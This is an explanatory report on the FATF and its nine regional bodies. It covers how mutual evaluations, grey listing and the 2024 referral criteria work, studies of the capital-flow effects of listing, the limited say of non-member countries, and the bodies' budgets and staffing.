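# FATF-style regional bodies and the extension of international standards to states without regulatory capacity

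## What are the FATF-style regional bodies, and how do they relate to the FATF?

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body in Paris that writes the world's standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing, which means raising or moving money for weapons of mass destruction. It has 40 members: 38 countries and territories, plus the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. Its standards reach far beyond that membership. By the FATF's own count, over 200 jurisdictions have committed to them. (A jurisdiction can be a state, or a territory with its own financial law, such as the Cayman Islands.)

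Most of those places have no seat in the FATF. They belong instead to one of nine FATF-style regional bodies (FSRBs, or simply regional bodies), which commit their members to the FATF standards and evaluate how well the members apply them. The FATF and the nine regional bodies together form the global network. Its members range from the United States and China to Niue and Tuvalu, and many of their governments have few people who could enforce a technical financial standard. Extending oversight of artificial intelligence to states without their own regulator poses a similar problem.

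### The FATF, its standards and its reviews

The G7 created the FATF at its Paris summit in July 1989. The founding text is one short paragraph in the drugs section of the summit's economic declaration, and no treaty has followed it. De Vido (2015), in *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)*, a legal commentary printed with the mandate, describes a body with no binding constitution whose acts are "mere recommendations". For its first three decades the FATF was formally temporary, and ministers renewed it term by term. Yet De Vido argues that it has come to resemble an international organisation, partly because its review system changes the laws that national parliaments pass. Its top organ is the Plenary, which includes all members, meets at least three times a year and decides by consensus.

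The FATF's standards are the 40 Recommendations, under which countries should criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing, require banks and certain other businesses to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, supervise those businesses, freeze and confiscate criminal assets, and help foreign investigators. The FATF does not investigate and cannot seize funds, so national authorities must do all of this work.

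The network uses mutual evaluations to check whether countries are meeting the FATF standards. Officials from other countries examine a jurisdiction's laws and institutions, visit it, and write a report that the evaluating body publishes. The report contains two sets of ratings. Technical compliance ratings show whether a country has the laws and institutions required by each of the 40 Recommendations, on a four-step scale from compliant to non-compliant. Effectiveness ratings measure results against 11 "Immediate Outcomes", including whether supervisors change how banks behave, whether financial intelligence leads to cases, and whether launderers go to prison and lose their money. The eleventh outcome is that sanctions against weapons financing stop people from moving funds. Each outcome is rated "high", "substantial", "moderate" or "low". The Isle of Man Gambling Supervision Commission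 describes "high" as an outcome achieved "to a very large extent", with only minor improvements needed.

Two scales are necessary because a country can do well on the first and badly on the second. For example, its parliament can quickly pass a model law that the police may never use.

These reports also stand for years before they are replaced. The calendar in the FATF's *Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering (APG)* lists Fiji's last evaluation in 2016 and the discussion of its next one in July 2027. Nepal and Laos, last evaluated in 2023, are next due for discussion in July 2031. Meanwhile, a poor report can contribute to a country being placed on the grey list, the FATF's public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring.

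### The nine bodies

The regional bodies were formed at different times and under different legal arrangements. The seats listed below come from APG's *FATF-Style Regional Bodies (FSRBs)*, and the overlap column compares each body's membership with the FATF's current list of 38 countries. Memberships change, so counts marked "about" may be off by a state or two.

| Body | Founded | Seat | Members | Of these, also in the FATF | Parent organisation |
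|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APG (Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering) | 1997 | Sydney | 42, with Afghanistan inactive | 12 | None |
| CFATF (Caribbean Financial Action Task Force) | 1992 | Port of Spain | about 24 | 0 | None |
| EAG (Eurasian Group) | 2004 | Moscow | 9 | 3 (China, India, and Russia under suspension) | None |
| ESAAMLG (Eastern and Southern Africa Anti-Money Laundering Group) | 1999 | Dar es Salaam | just over 20 | 1 (South Africa) | None |
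| GABAC (Action Group against Money Laundering in Central Africa) | 2000 | Libreville | about 7 | 0 | Economic and Monetary Community of Central Africa |
| GAFILAT (Financial Action Task Force of Latin America) | 2000 | Buenos Aires | about 18 | 3 (Argentina, Brazil, Mexico) | None |
| GIABA (Inter-Governmental Action Group against Money Laundering in West Africa) | 2000 | Dakar | about 17 | 0 | Economic Community of West African States |
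| MENAFATF (Middle East and North Africa Financial Action Task Force) | 2004 | Manama | about 21 | 1 (Saudi Arabia) | None |
| MONEYVAL (Committee of Experts on the Evaluation of Anti-Money Laundering Measures) | 1997 | Strasbourg | about 33 | 1 (Israel) | Council of Europe |

Published figures disagree, mostly because web pages are out of date. EAG's *FATF-style regional bodies* gives the number of bodies as eight and then lists nine, probably because somebody added GABAC, the last to gain recognition, without correcting the total. The APG states that ten of its members also sit in the FATF, but the two organisations' member lists have 12 names in common, probably because Malaysia and Indonesia joined the FATF after the APG's figure was written. Membership also changes. ESAAMLG admitted the Democratic Republic of the Congo, already a member of GABAC, as a full member at its August 2025 meetings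 in Addis Ababa, according to EAG (2025), which attended. The country has since left the grey list, in October 2026, according to the Finnish financial supervisor's summary of FATF meetings, FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026).

Countries fairly often belong to more than one body. China and India, for example, belong to the FATF, the APG and the EAG. When a country belongs to both the FATF and a regional body, the two can evaluate it together, as the FATF and the APG did in their 2026 report on Canada. The first three reports that the APG adopted in the current round of evaluations, at its July 2026 meeting in Brunei, were all joint, according to APG (2026).

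As the table's overlap column shows, 19 of the FATF's 38 countries belong to a regional body, counting China and India once each. The other 19 are western European states and Türkiye, and none is an ordinary member of any regional body. The EAG describes membership of a regional body as a condition for joining the FATF, but that can only apply to new members. Of the 19 countries that belong to a regional body, 12 are in the APG. The Caribbean, Central African and West African bodies have no FATF members, so nearly 50 jurisdictions have no government of their own present when the FATF adopts a standard.

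### Associate membership

Those jurisdictions instead take part through associate membership, which belongs to the regional body rather than to its individual members. Under the 2012–2020 mandate, the FATF Plenary decides whether a group qualifies as a regional body. A body that qualifies commits to endorse the FATF Recommendations and guidance, to promote them among its members through mutual evaluations that use the common method and publish the results, and to take part in developing the standards. In return, its delegates may attend the open and closed sessions of the Plenary and join the working groups. However, the Plenary consists only of FATF members, and it makes decisions by their consensus.

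How much influence this gives is hard to establish. *The participation of low and middle-income countries*, a study by the Norway-based corruption research centre U4, notes that most low- and middle-income countries engage with the FATF through the regional bodies, and that the criteria for forming each working group are unclear. Its summary reports a complaint from a small literature that the FATF does not disclose how far the regional bodies actually shape its decisions. The complaint is plausible but difficult to test from outside, since the negotiations take place largely in closed session.

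The FATF has at least acknowledged the gap through its Guest Initiative, which brings individual members of regional bodies to its meetings for a year. In July 2025 it named Jamaica and Nigeria as the next two guests, for the plenaries of October 2025, February 2026 and June 2026 (FATF, 2025). They followed the Cayman Islands and Senegal. All four come from the Caribbean and West African bodies, which have no FATF members. A guest seat for three plenaries is still modest, and none of the four is from Central Africa.

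### The High-Level Principles

The FATF's *High-Level Principles* (2012) set out the terms of the relationship, listing rights and obligations for both the FATF and the regional bodies. The FATF Plenary adopted the document in October 2012, and the FATF revised it in 2016, in 2018 (adding an annex on financial governance) and most recently in February 2019. Like nearly everything else in this relationship, it is not based on a treaty.

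Under the High-Level Principles, only the FATF sets the standards. This was less clear in the early days. Before the CFATF had a secretariat, Caribbean governments had drawn up 19 recommendations to address the region's particular problems, alongside the FATF's 40. In the Kingston Declaration of November 1992, ministers promised to implement both sets, according to the CFATF's account of its origins. A regional body can now argue for changes to the standards through its associate membership and help its members fit them to local conditions, but it cannot set separate standards of equal standing.

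The FATF has sole authority over the text of the standards, but there is no hierarchy between it and the regional bodies that apply them. The FATF calls itself and the regional bodies "interdependent partners", and the working group that manages their relations has two co-chairs, one from an FATF member and one from a member of a regional body. The Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering (APG), for example, has its own terms of reference, which its 13 founding members first adopted in 1997, and a mandate that its members' ministers have fixed until 2028. Its members fund it, and its secretariat answers to them.

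To qualify, a regional body must also have at least six members, and those members must agree to implement the Recommendations. The minimum presumably exists because members review one another, and in a very small group assessors would soon be reviewing the people who had just reviewed them. GABAC, with about seven members, is close to the minimum.

Finally, the principles state that all the bodies share an interest in the FATF's reputation. This is why the FATF can concern itself with the work of organisations it does not control. A bank in Frankfurt that looks up a country's ratings is unlikely to care whether the FATF or GIABA produced them, so if one regional body gives generous ratings, the ratings from all the bodies lose value.

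### Autonomy and a single standard

The autonomy of the FATF-style regional bodies is in tension with the goal of a single global standard. A single standard is useful only if a "substantial" rating means about the same thing in every region, so someone must be able to correct a body that misapplies the ratings. But each regional body adopts its own reports, elects its own officers and answers to its own members, who are also the countries under review.

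The FATF has few formal powers over the regional bodies. Its Plenary decides who counts as a regional body, so it can withhold recognition. Withdrawing recognition would be a severe step and a hard one to take, because it would leave all the body's members with nobody to evaluate them. The FATF therefore relies on softer means, chiefly common procedures and a quality and consistency review, in which outside reviewers and the rest of the network check a report before publication. Ministers backed this approach in the declaration that accompanies the FATF's *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force*, where they promise to ensure that all bodies "adhere to shared high-level principles" and hold their own members to account.

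Russia is the clearest example of the regional bodies' autonomy from the FATF. The FATF suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023, exactly a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. Ukrinform's *FATF suspends Russia's membership* quotes the FATF's statement, which said that Russia must still implement the standards and pay its dues, and would "retain its rights as an EAG member". The EAG has continued much as before. It is based in Moscow, and its Plenary has since re-elected Yury Chikhanchin, director of Russia's financial monitoring service, as chair for 2026–2027, according to the People's Bank of China, which sent delegates.

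An official of a suspended member now chairs one of the FATF's associate members, which can be read as a serious weakness. But the FATF chose this arrangement knowingly, and there is a decent argument for it. Russia has at least accepted an evaluation in principle by belonging to the EAG, and it would have no obligation to undergo one if it belonged to no body at all. It is unclear whether an EAG evaluation would be demanding, and the absence of hierarchy makes that question awkward to raise.

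In most places the tension is less dramatic and concerns resources. All the regional bodies must evaluate to the same quality, but some have far less money and staff than others.

### What a state needs to run the standard

The same gap between accepting a standard and being able to apply it exists inside countries. Regulatory capacity means the legal powers, trained staff, money and independence a state needs to apply a standard as well as adopt it. For the FATF standard that comes down to a set of institutions, each of which depends on the one before:

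- A law that makes laundering and terrorist financing crimes, obliges banks and other businesses to know their customers and report suspicions, and lets courts confiscate the proceeds.
- Supervisors who inspect those businesses and can punish the ones that ignore the law. Without them few reports arrive, or a flood of useless ones.
- A financial intelligence unit, the national office that receives the reports, compares them with other information and passes on the ones that look like crime.
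- Investigators who can follow money through company records and foreign accounts, which takes different training from ordinary police work.
- Prosecutors willing and able to bring the case, sometimes against people with political friends.
- Courts that can hear it within a reasonable time and order confiscation, and that can answer requests from courts abroad.

Enforcement depends on every stage working. If a country has an excellent financial intelligence unit but no trained investigators, nobody will follow up on the unit's files, and the country's effectiveness ratings will be low even if its laws are good.

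A government can join a regional body before any of this exists. To join the APG, it must commit without reservation to taking active steps towards the necessary laws. If it has not enacted them when it applies, it must do so "very shortly after admission". A government can be an observer, the status below membership, without having started any implementation. This approach makes sense for a network that wants everyone to join, but it means that membership is evidence of a government's promises and tells us little about its capacity to keep them.

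A regional body can then help countries build the laws and institutions they need. The FATF says the APG helps countries with laws on the proceeds of crime, confiscation and extradition, gives guidance on systems for reporting and investigating suspicious transactions, and helps establish financial intelligence units. The APG says that it mainly coordinates and supports training and other technical assistance, which individual members and donors may provide, and that it does not investigate cases.

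Progress is slow even in the early steps. In August 2025 ESAAMLG welcomed the admission of Mozambique's financial intelligence unit to the Egmont Group, the international association that serves as the main channel for such units to exchange information. It was the fifteenth unit from the region to join. ESAAMLG dates from 1999 and has just over 20 members, so after a quarter of a century several of them still had a unit outside the Egmont Group, or perhaps no working unit at all.

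## How does a standard written by about 40 members come to apply to more than 200 jurisdictions?

A regional body will admit a government whose institutions do not yet work, so joining is easy. Staying out, or joining and doing nothing, does a government more harm. A member government makes a political commitment, officials from other countries evaluate it, and its regional body follows up on their findings. If the ratings are bad enough, an FATF review group takes over the case, and the country may end up on a public list. Governments formally consent to most of this, partly because they know how banks and lenders treat listed countries.

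### A commitment without a treaty

No treaty requires states to apply the FATF Recommendations as such, but parts of them draw on United Nations conventions and Security Council resolutions that do bind states. A state that has ratified the UN convention on terrorist financing, for example, must make such financing a crime even if it has never dealt with the FATF. But most of the detail, such as which customers a bank must check and what a supervisor must inspect, comes from the FATF's text. A government makes a political promise to apply that text when it joins a regional body.

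Governments that commit to the FATF's standards also commit to later changes in them. In 2018 and 2019 the FATF extended its rules to businesses that trade or hold crypto-assets, and in March 2022 it tightened the rules on finding out who really owns a company. Governments that had committed years earlier had to adapt. Evaluation rules spread in a similar way. Under the FATF's *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up* (2019), the regional bodies' procedures should in principle match the FATF's or come close to them. When the FATF amended its procedures in 2022, ESAAMLG rewrote its own to fit (ESAAMLG, 2025).

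Chase, Keatinge and Reimer, whom U4 cites, object in a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence and security think tank, that the FATF itself has no founding convention. Without a treaty, nobody can take a government to court for ignoring a Recommendation, but a government that thinks the FATF has treated it unfairly also has no agreed text to appeal to.

### The blacklist of 2000–2006

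At first the FATF listed jurisdictions without waiting for promises from them. It named 15 as "non-cooperative countries and territories" in June 2000 and had added eight more by September 2001, according to dates in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), a paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The 23 ranged in size from Russia and Indonesia to Nauru and Niue. None of them belonged to the FATF at the time, though Russia, Indonesia and Israel have since joined.

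The IMF, which lends to governments in financial trouble and reviews the economies of nearly every state, disliked the FATF's blacklist. It was considering whether to add the FATF Recommendations to the international standards against which it and the World Bank assess countries. Those assessments are voluntary and use the same method for every country, whereas the blacklist was involuntary and the FATF judged outsiders by a different method from the one it used on its own members. IMF staff raised this with the FATF in July 2001 and called the approach "name and shame", according to Kyriakos-Saad's *The Methodology for Assessing Compliance with Anti-Money Laundering*.

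In July 2002 the IMF's board agreed to endorse the Recommendations if the FATF met four conditions, including holding no further blacklisting round during a 12-month trial of joint assessments. The FATF accepted in October and also agreed to use a new common method for its future evaluations. The IMF completed its endorsement in November. The endorsement probably did as much as the regional bodies to make the standard universal, because almost every state belongs to the IMF and wants its good opinion.

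The FATF removed jurisdictions from its blacklist one by one, ending with Myanmar in October 2006. The present review process, based on published evaluations, replaced the blacklist from 2007. A country on the grey list has agreed to a plan for fixing its weaknesses. The FATF still decides alone which countries go on the list.

### From evaluation to referral

Twelve bodies now share the evaluations: the FATF, the nine regional bodies, the IMF and the World Bank. They coordinate their calendars so that each country is evaluated once per round. Each evaluation report includes key recommended actions, and the country then has to show progress on them. Under the FATF's procedures (FATF 2022, last amended in June 2026), a round lasts six years and countries have three years after their evaluation to fix the problems it found. Countries that fail to do so face a range of measures, which can include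 a public statement of concern.

A regional body runs the evaluation and ordinary follow-up of its own members, but it does not decide which of them the FATF lists. The FATF leads the review process for the whole global network through its International Co-operation Review Group (FATF, 2024). Four regional sub-groups do the detailed work, covering Africa and the Middle East, the Americas, Asia and the Pacific, and Europe and Eurasia.

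For the fourth round of evaluations, which began in the 2010s and has now given way to a fifth, the IMF's *2023 Review of the Fund's Anti-Money Laundering* (2023) gives the thresholds for referral. A country qualified on its ratings if it met any one of these tests:

- 20 or more of the 40 Recommendations rated non-compliant or partially compliant, the two lower grades.
- Either of those grades on three or more of six core Recommendations (3, 5, 6, 10, 11 and 20), which cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, terrorism sanctions, customer checks, record-keeping and suspicious transaction reports.
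- "Low" effectiveness on six or more of the 11 outcomes.
- "Low" or "moderate" effectiveness on nine or more outcomes, with at least two of them "low".

A country with good laws can easily fail the last test. Seven moderate outcomes, two low ones and two substantial ones would be enough, and that is a fairly ordinary result for a state short of investigators.

Besides reviewing countries because of their ratings, the FATF could review a country that a member or a regional body had nominated because of a specific risk, though Kida and Paetzold describe this as rare and say it required a consensus of FATF members. It could also review a country for not taking part in a regional body or for blocking timely publication of its evaluation. A government that never committed to the standards could therefore face the same review as one that did but fell short, which makes membership much less voluntary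 than it looks.

A country that met the thresholds had one year to address its weaknesses. The FATF then gave priority to countries whose financial sectors held assets of US$5 billion or more. If it judged a country's progress insufficient, it drew up an action plan with the government and required a high-level political commitment to the plan. According to the FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2024), a grey-listed country has committed to fix its weaknesses within agreed timeframes.

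Governments give that commitment under pressure. According to Kida and Paetzold, a government that will not agree to a plan or give the commitment goes on the black list instead. The FATF calls on other countries to apply extra checks and countermeasures to those on the black list. To leave the grey list, a country must complete its plan. The FATF then sends a team to confirm that the reforms are under way and that the government has the will and the institutions to sustain them.

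Mauritius was on the grey list in February 2021. By July 2025, it was the only country in the region with one of the top two grades on all 40 Recommendations, according to allAfrica's *ESAAMLG Secretariat Leads Two-Day Mission in Mauritius*. ESAAMLG's executive secretary still led a team to Port Louis that month, two years before the country's next evaluation, to brief ministers on the changed rules and on the risk that the review group would prioritise Mauritius again. The visit was sensible, because a country with good technical grades can still do badly on the effectiveness tests.

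### The criteria of October 2024

IMF staff thought that the FATF relied too heavily on ratings and on one measure of financial size, and in 2023 they asked it to concentrate on countries that endanger the international financial system. The poorest countries complained that their ratings tended to trigger referral because they lacked staff and money, and that a listing then made money scarcer.

On 17 October 2024 the FATF (2024) announced new criteria for deciding which referred countries it will actively review in the next round. A country must still meet the referral thresholds.

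| | Fourth round | New round |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with priority for review | Those with financial-sector assets of US$5 billion or more | FATF members; countries on the World Bank's high-income list, unless they have two banks or fewer; countries with financial-sector assets above US$10 billion, measured by broad money |
| Least developed countries, as the UN defines them | No separate rule in the IMF's account | No priority, unless the FATF agrees that they pose a significant risk |
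| Time before possible listing | One year | Up to two years for least developed countries that enter the process |

Broad money is roughly the cash and bank deposits in an economy. Doubling the size threshold removes many small economies, and the special rule removes most of the poorest ones, even those with larger banking sectors. A rich country is no longer exempt just because its financial sector is small, unless it has almost no banks.

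The FATF expects the change to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the coming round. O'Donoghue (2024) reports in *FATF President reveals new rules for deciding how countries are 'grey listed'* that the FATF's president, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, put the reduction at 47%. Her figure seems to cover all listings, not just those of low-capacity countries, so it may be a different estimate. She also said that any FATF member meeting the referral criteria would enter the process automatically, which she described as raising the bar for the membership. There is little evidence yet to test either estimate, because the APG adopted its first reports of the new round only in July 2026, and a poor country that does badly has at least a year before it can be listed.

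The FATF was still applying its old criteria in the month it announced the new ones. At its October 2024 plenary it removed Senegal from the grey list and added Algeria, Angola, Côte d'Ivoire and Lebanon, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF outcomes of plenary on 23-25 October 2024* (2024). Angola is on the UN's list of least developed countries, so under the new rules the FATF would first have had to agree that it posed a significant risk.

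The reform is reasonable, but it still uses size as a stand-in for risk. Broad money counts deposits held in a country and is a poor guide to the money that passes through companies registered there. A small middle-income territory that specialises in shell companies could fall below the threshold. Tom Keatinge of RUSI welcomed the attempt to match scrutiny to risk, but in RUSI's *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024) he called for higher standards for the international financial centres that "continue to facilitate global illicit flows".

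### What a listing costs

The grey list imposes no sanctions, so its force comes from how other institutions respond to it. A bank that handles payments for a listed country may have to check them more closely, or may drop the customers instead if that business is small. Investors may treat the list as a quick guide to risk. A listed country is also unlikely to qualify for the IMF's Flexible Credit Line, a loan facility for countries with strong policies, if the listing reflects poor supervision of the financial sector.

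According to U4, Australian and US banks closed accounts in Vanuatu after a poor APG report in 2015 led to the country's grey-listing. The European Commission also put Vanuatu on its own high-risk list. Vanuatu passed new laws and left the grey list in 2018, but it remained on the European one.

Kida and Paetzold tried to measure the average effect of a listing on capital inflows, which one country's experience cannot show. They took quarterly figures for 89 emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017 and marked the quarters around each listing. A simple comparison would mislead, because a country with weak financial controls probably has other problems that deter investors. The study could not include every possible explanation, because 15 domestic variables, 22 international ones, and their transformations and interactions produced 2,842 candidates.

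They therefore used lasso, a form of regression that charges a penalty for the size of each coefficient, so that variables with little to contribute drop out. The procedure had three steps:

1. One lasso selected the variables that best predicted capital inflows.
2. Another lasso selected the variables that best predicted a listing.
3. An ordinary regression estimated the effect of listing on inflows, with every variable from either selection as a control.

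The middle step matters because a variable closely tied to listing can bias the result even if its own link with inflows is weak.

An FATF listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an estimated 7.6% of quarterly GDP, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.6% to 10.5%. Foreign direct investment falls by an estimated 3.0% of quarterly GDP, portfolio investment by 2.9%, and other flows, such as bank loans and trade credit, by 3.6%. Each component was estimated separately, so the three do not add up to the total. For a country that produces US$40 billion a year, the total estimate means about US$760 million less coming in during a quarter.

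U4 reports this as a 7.9% fall in foreign direct investment, which gets both the number and the outcome wrong. Kida and Paetzold also misdescribe the interval as the range within which most countries' losses fall. It measures uncertainty about the average, and individual countries' losses could vary far more.

There are good reasons to treat 7.6% as an upper-end figure:

- It depends on the window. The main estimate covers three quarters either side of the announcement. With one quarter either side, the fall is 4.8%. A wider window may catch early reactions to a listing, or it may catch unrelated trouble.
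- Listings are rare. They make up about 0.7% of the observations, and after gaps in the data only 28 listed countries remained. Kida and Paetzold rebalanced the sample in several ways and still got falls of 6.3% to 7.5%, but resampling cannot supply new cases.
- The listings cluster. The FATF listed 23 countries in February 2010 alone, just after the global financial crisis. The model includes year effects and measures of global conditions, which may not fully separate the listings from the aftermath.
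- The sample mixes the old blacklist with the grey list. Russia and Hungary, for instance, count as listed countries only because of the blacklist of 2000–2006.

Earlier studies found smaller effects. Kida and Paetzold's survey includes a study of 38 tax havens that found little systematic effect and one of Latin America and the Caribbean that found direct investment fell by only 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points of GDP. The most direct evidence in the survey comes from Collin, Cook and Soramaki, who used records from SWIFT, the messaging network for international payments. They found 7–10% fewer payments going to listed countries but no consistent change in payments leaving them.

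A later working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), also found that inflows fall, but by much less. It combined similar machine-learning methods with a test for a sudden break when the FATF publishes its list. Inflows fell by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, or US$130–260 million a quarter for the same US$40 billion economy. The break at publication was 1.2–1.4 percentage points. After a country left the list, inflows recovered only 40–70% of the loss, perhaps because a bank that has closed a relationship has little reason to spend money reopening it.

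The two results are closer than they look. Lagarda and Verastegui exclude market movements from before a listing was published, when the bad evaluation was already public. Their figure is therefore better evidence for the effect of the list itself, while the larger one probably includes some of the effect of being a country that gets listed. They also mention a 2024 study of FATF blacklisting by Case-Ruchala and Nance, whose estimates changed with the choice of sample and the definition of a listing. The direction of the effect on inflows now seems fairly secure, but its size still seems uncertain.

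These studies show that being listed harms a country, which explains why a finance minister would promise a great deal to avoid it. None of them measures money laundering or shows whether such promises lead to working institutions.

### Who speaks for the non-members

The governments most exposed to the list have less formal say over it than FATF members do. They take part under their regional body's name, which the IMF says gives them access to documents and a chance to help draft standards. But decisions need the consensus of FATF members only, so any of the 40 can in effect block a proposal, while the more than 160 other jurisdictions cannot.

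U4 has collected the objections. The African Union Commission pointed out in 2019 that South Africa was the only FATF member on the continent. Moraes, an academic, argues that the regional bodies spend too much of their effort monitoring compliance and too little shaping the standards. Van Duyne and colleagues object that the same Plenary writes the rules and makes the final decisions on compliance, with no formal way to challenge them. When the FATF listed Morocco in February 2021, local experts asked why Luxembourg was not on the list.

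That month's list gives the complaint of bias some support, since none of its 19 jurisdictions was an FATF member. But a fair test could produce the same result, because FATF members are mostly richer and have more investigators and supervisors. The FATF has also listed its own members, including Greece and Turkey in 2010 and Argentina in 2011. Automatic entry for members, if the FATF enforces it, would answer the complaint more convincingly than a statement would.

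The FATF defends the arrangement by saying in the High-Level Principles that it depends on the regional bodies' input as much as on its own members'. It can point to public consultations before the 2012 revision and to the guest seats it now offers. It also argues that the poorest countries have the most to gain from the standard, since corruption, tax evasion and organised crime take money that would otherwise pay for schools and hospitals. This is a fair reason to want the standard applied in Niger or Laos, but it does not justify denying their governments a vote on its content.

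Some organisations can influence the FATF's standards without a vote. The IMF is only an observer, but its staff say they secured several changes to the rules on company ownership in 2022, including a requirement that procurement officials have access to ownership information. The IMF had specialists who could draft the text and argue for it. Most small governments lack such specialists, which suggests that extra staff might help them nearly as much as extra rights.

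The regional bodies may also have had some influence of this kind. ESAAMLG began a study of the money behind poaching in 2013–14 after Namibia's representative raised the problem, and the FATF later ran its own project on the illegal wildlife trade. The sequence suggests that the first led to the second but does not prove it.

The most ambitious proposal comes from the FACTI Panel, a UN-backed group on financial integrity. In 2021 it recommended a constituency system, in which groups of countries would share seats so that every jurisdiction had formal representation. Stephenson, another author whom U4 cites, objects that equal votes could water down the standards. The objection has some force while the FATF works by consensus, because each new seat adds a veto. A constituency system would probably need majority voting, so present members would have to give up the power to block decisions.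 The 2024 reform spares many poor countries from listing, but they must still apply the same 40 Recommendations and undergo the same evaluation, and they have no more say than before over what either requires.

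## What money, staff and assessors do the regional bodies have?

Every evaluation takes more than a year. Officials on loan from other governments judge the evidence, while a secretariat organises the visit, edits the report and takes it through review. A regional body has to find assessors for all its members, including those that cannot lend officials in return. At least two of the nine bodies, the APG and MONEYVAL, were looking for more staff when the new round began.

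### Budgets and secretariats

For scale, the FATF itself had a budget of €12.9 million in about 2022, according to *FATF grows its budget by €1M to €12.9M last year*, an undated trade-press article from AML Intelligence. Salaries took €9.35 million (72%) and accounted for most of the €1 million increase on the year before. The FATF (2025) reports a staff of 68 in its annual report for 2023–24, including 51 in policy posts and 8 on loan from member governments.

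The regional bodies' figures are patchier:

| Body | Staff | Money | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | 68 in 2023–24 | €12.9 million in about 2022 | Members, with some voluntary contributions |
| MONEYVAL | 18 at the end of 2024 | One voluntary contribution in 2024, from Romania | Council of Europe, with voluntary contributions and staff on loan |
| APG | Some posts vacant in 2024–25 | Surplus of A$40,152 in 2024–25 | Members' fees, with donors including New Zealand and Canada |
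| ESAAMLG | No figure announced with the 2026/27 budget | 2026/27 budget approved in August 2025, amount not announced | Members, with donors including Germany and the African Development Bank |

MONEYVAL had a secretariat of 18 people to evaluate 33 jurisdictions at the end of 2024, according to its *Annual Report for 2024* (2025). Twelve were administrators, who do most of the professional work, and six of those were officials on loan from Andorra, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Malta, Monaco and the United Kingdom. The secretariat also serves the states that have joined the Council of Europe's convention on money laundering. The FATF has about three times as many staff per member, though it also writes the standards and runs the listing process for the whole network.

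Secondees cost the secretariat little and gain knowledge they can use when they return home, but they work for governments that the body evaluates. MONEYVAL began evaluating Armenia in 2024, the same year an Armenian official was on its staff. The secretariat presumably kept that official out of the evaluation, which is harder to do in an office of 18 people than in one of 68.

Comparable figures for the other six bodies are harder to find, though they may be published. The CFATF (2026), for example, released its 2024–25 annual report in April 2026. ESAAMLG has become less open. In September 2025, the *Annual Reports* list on its website had no yearly report after 2016–17, only special reports for its 20th and 25th anniversaries. ESAAMLG's members approved the audited accounts for 2024/25 at their August 2025 meetings, but the public notice gives no amounts.

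Information on unpaid contributions is even scarcer. A body that depends on fees from poor governments probably has some arrears, and these would affect its work more than the size of its approved budget. Neither ESAAMLG's notice nor the detailed account of the APG's finances discussed below mentions arrears.

### Who pays for the core work

In principle, members should pay for a regional body's secretariat and evaluations, which are its core work, and donors can pay for extras such as training. This is because a donor may leave when a project ends, and a secretariat that relies on one government for its salaries will find it awkward to criticise that government.

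The APG's members pay fees under a formula and adopt a budget every year, but donors have also begun to pay for core work. According to the APG, a voluntary contribution from Canada will support assessor training, technical assistance and the evaluations themselves. Nothing suggests that the money affected the 2026 report on Canada, which the APG produced jointly with the FATF. A smaller body evaluating its only large donor by itself would have less protection against the donor's influence.

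MONEYVAL is supported differently, as a committee of the Council of Europe, which employs its permanent staff. The Council also provides an office, a legal identity and a payroll that does not depend on 33 governments each paying a separate bill. However, MONEYVAL must compete for money with the Council's other work. In July 2024, its members discussed what extra resources they would need to run the new round as the FATF requires. The chair then asked governments for voluntary contributions, but MONEYVAL received only Romania's that year. Finland, Latvia and Luxembourg helped in kind by supporting three training events for assessors.

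GIABA and GABAC also sit inside larger regional organisations, so they have similar shelter and a similar dependence on their parents' priorities.

ESAAMLG's donor-funded projects show how hard it is to separate core work from extras. According to ESAAMLG, the African Development Bank is paying for a US$5.2 million project to help Burundi, Eritrea, Madagascar, Mozambique and South Sudan. This project is plainly an extra. The German development agency GIZ paid to set up a platform through which the region's financial intelligence units exchange information. This looks like an extra too, but once investigators rely on the platform, somebody has to maintain it after the donor leaves.

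Even the FATF, which has the richest members, has mixed funding. Its ministers promised in April 2024 to increase core funding while continuing to welcome voluntary contributions, according to the trade newsletter WTTL. Requiring members to pay for everything would probably do the most harm in regions such as eastern and southern Africa, where several members are among the world's poorest countries and higher fees would leave less money for their own supervisors.

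### The APG's long-term plan

The APG has planned further ahead than seems normal from most of this evidence. *參加 2025 年亞太防制洗錢組織年會（APG Annual Meeting）出國報告* (蘇, 葉 and colleagues, 2025), the Taiwanese delegates' official report on the group's August 2025 meeting in Tokyo, sets out the plan's budget options, staffing scheme and evaluation timetable in detail. The People's Bank of China's *The 27th Annual Meeting of the APG Held in Japan* (2025) lists the resource plan and the secondment policy among the meeting's main topics.

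Members agreed to several measures:

- They would extend the round to 2033, a year beyond the existing timetable, and adopt new dates at the 2026 meeting.
- They would ask the FATF to allow simpler evaluations for three of the smallest members.
- They would ask the IMF and the World Bank to carry out some of the evaluations.
- The secretariat would fill its vacant posts and bring in secondees.
- A working group would continue its review of the formula for members' fees.

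The extension seems to be taking effect. The August 2025 timetable scheduled the adoption of Nepal's report for 2030, but the FATF's calendar now lists it for July 2031.

Niue, whose report the APG adopted at the same meeting, illustrates the case for simpler evaluations. It has about 1,600 residents, one development bank, one remittance company and one lawyer whose business includes company and trust work. Its customs service has five people, and its financial intelligence unit had recently grown to two. The APG still had to rate it on all 40 Recommendations and all 11 outcomes. Under the APG's rules, the ratings put Niue into expedited follow-up, so it had to report again the next year. A lighter procedure would save work for both Niue and the APG, but the FATF would have to agree to it as an exception to the single standard.

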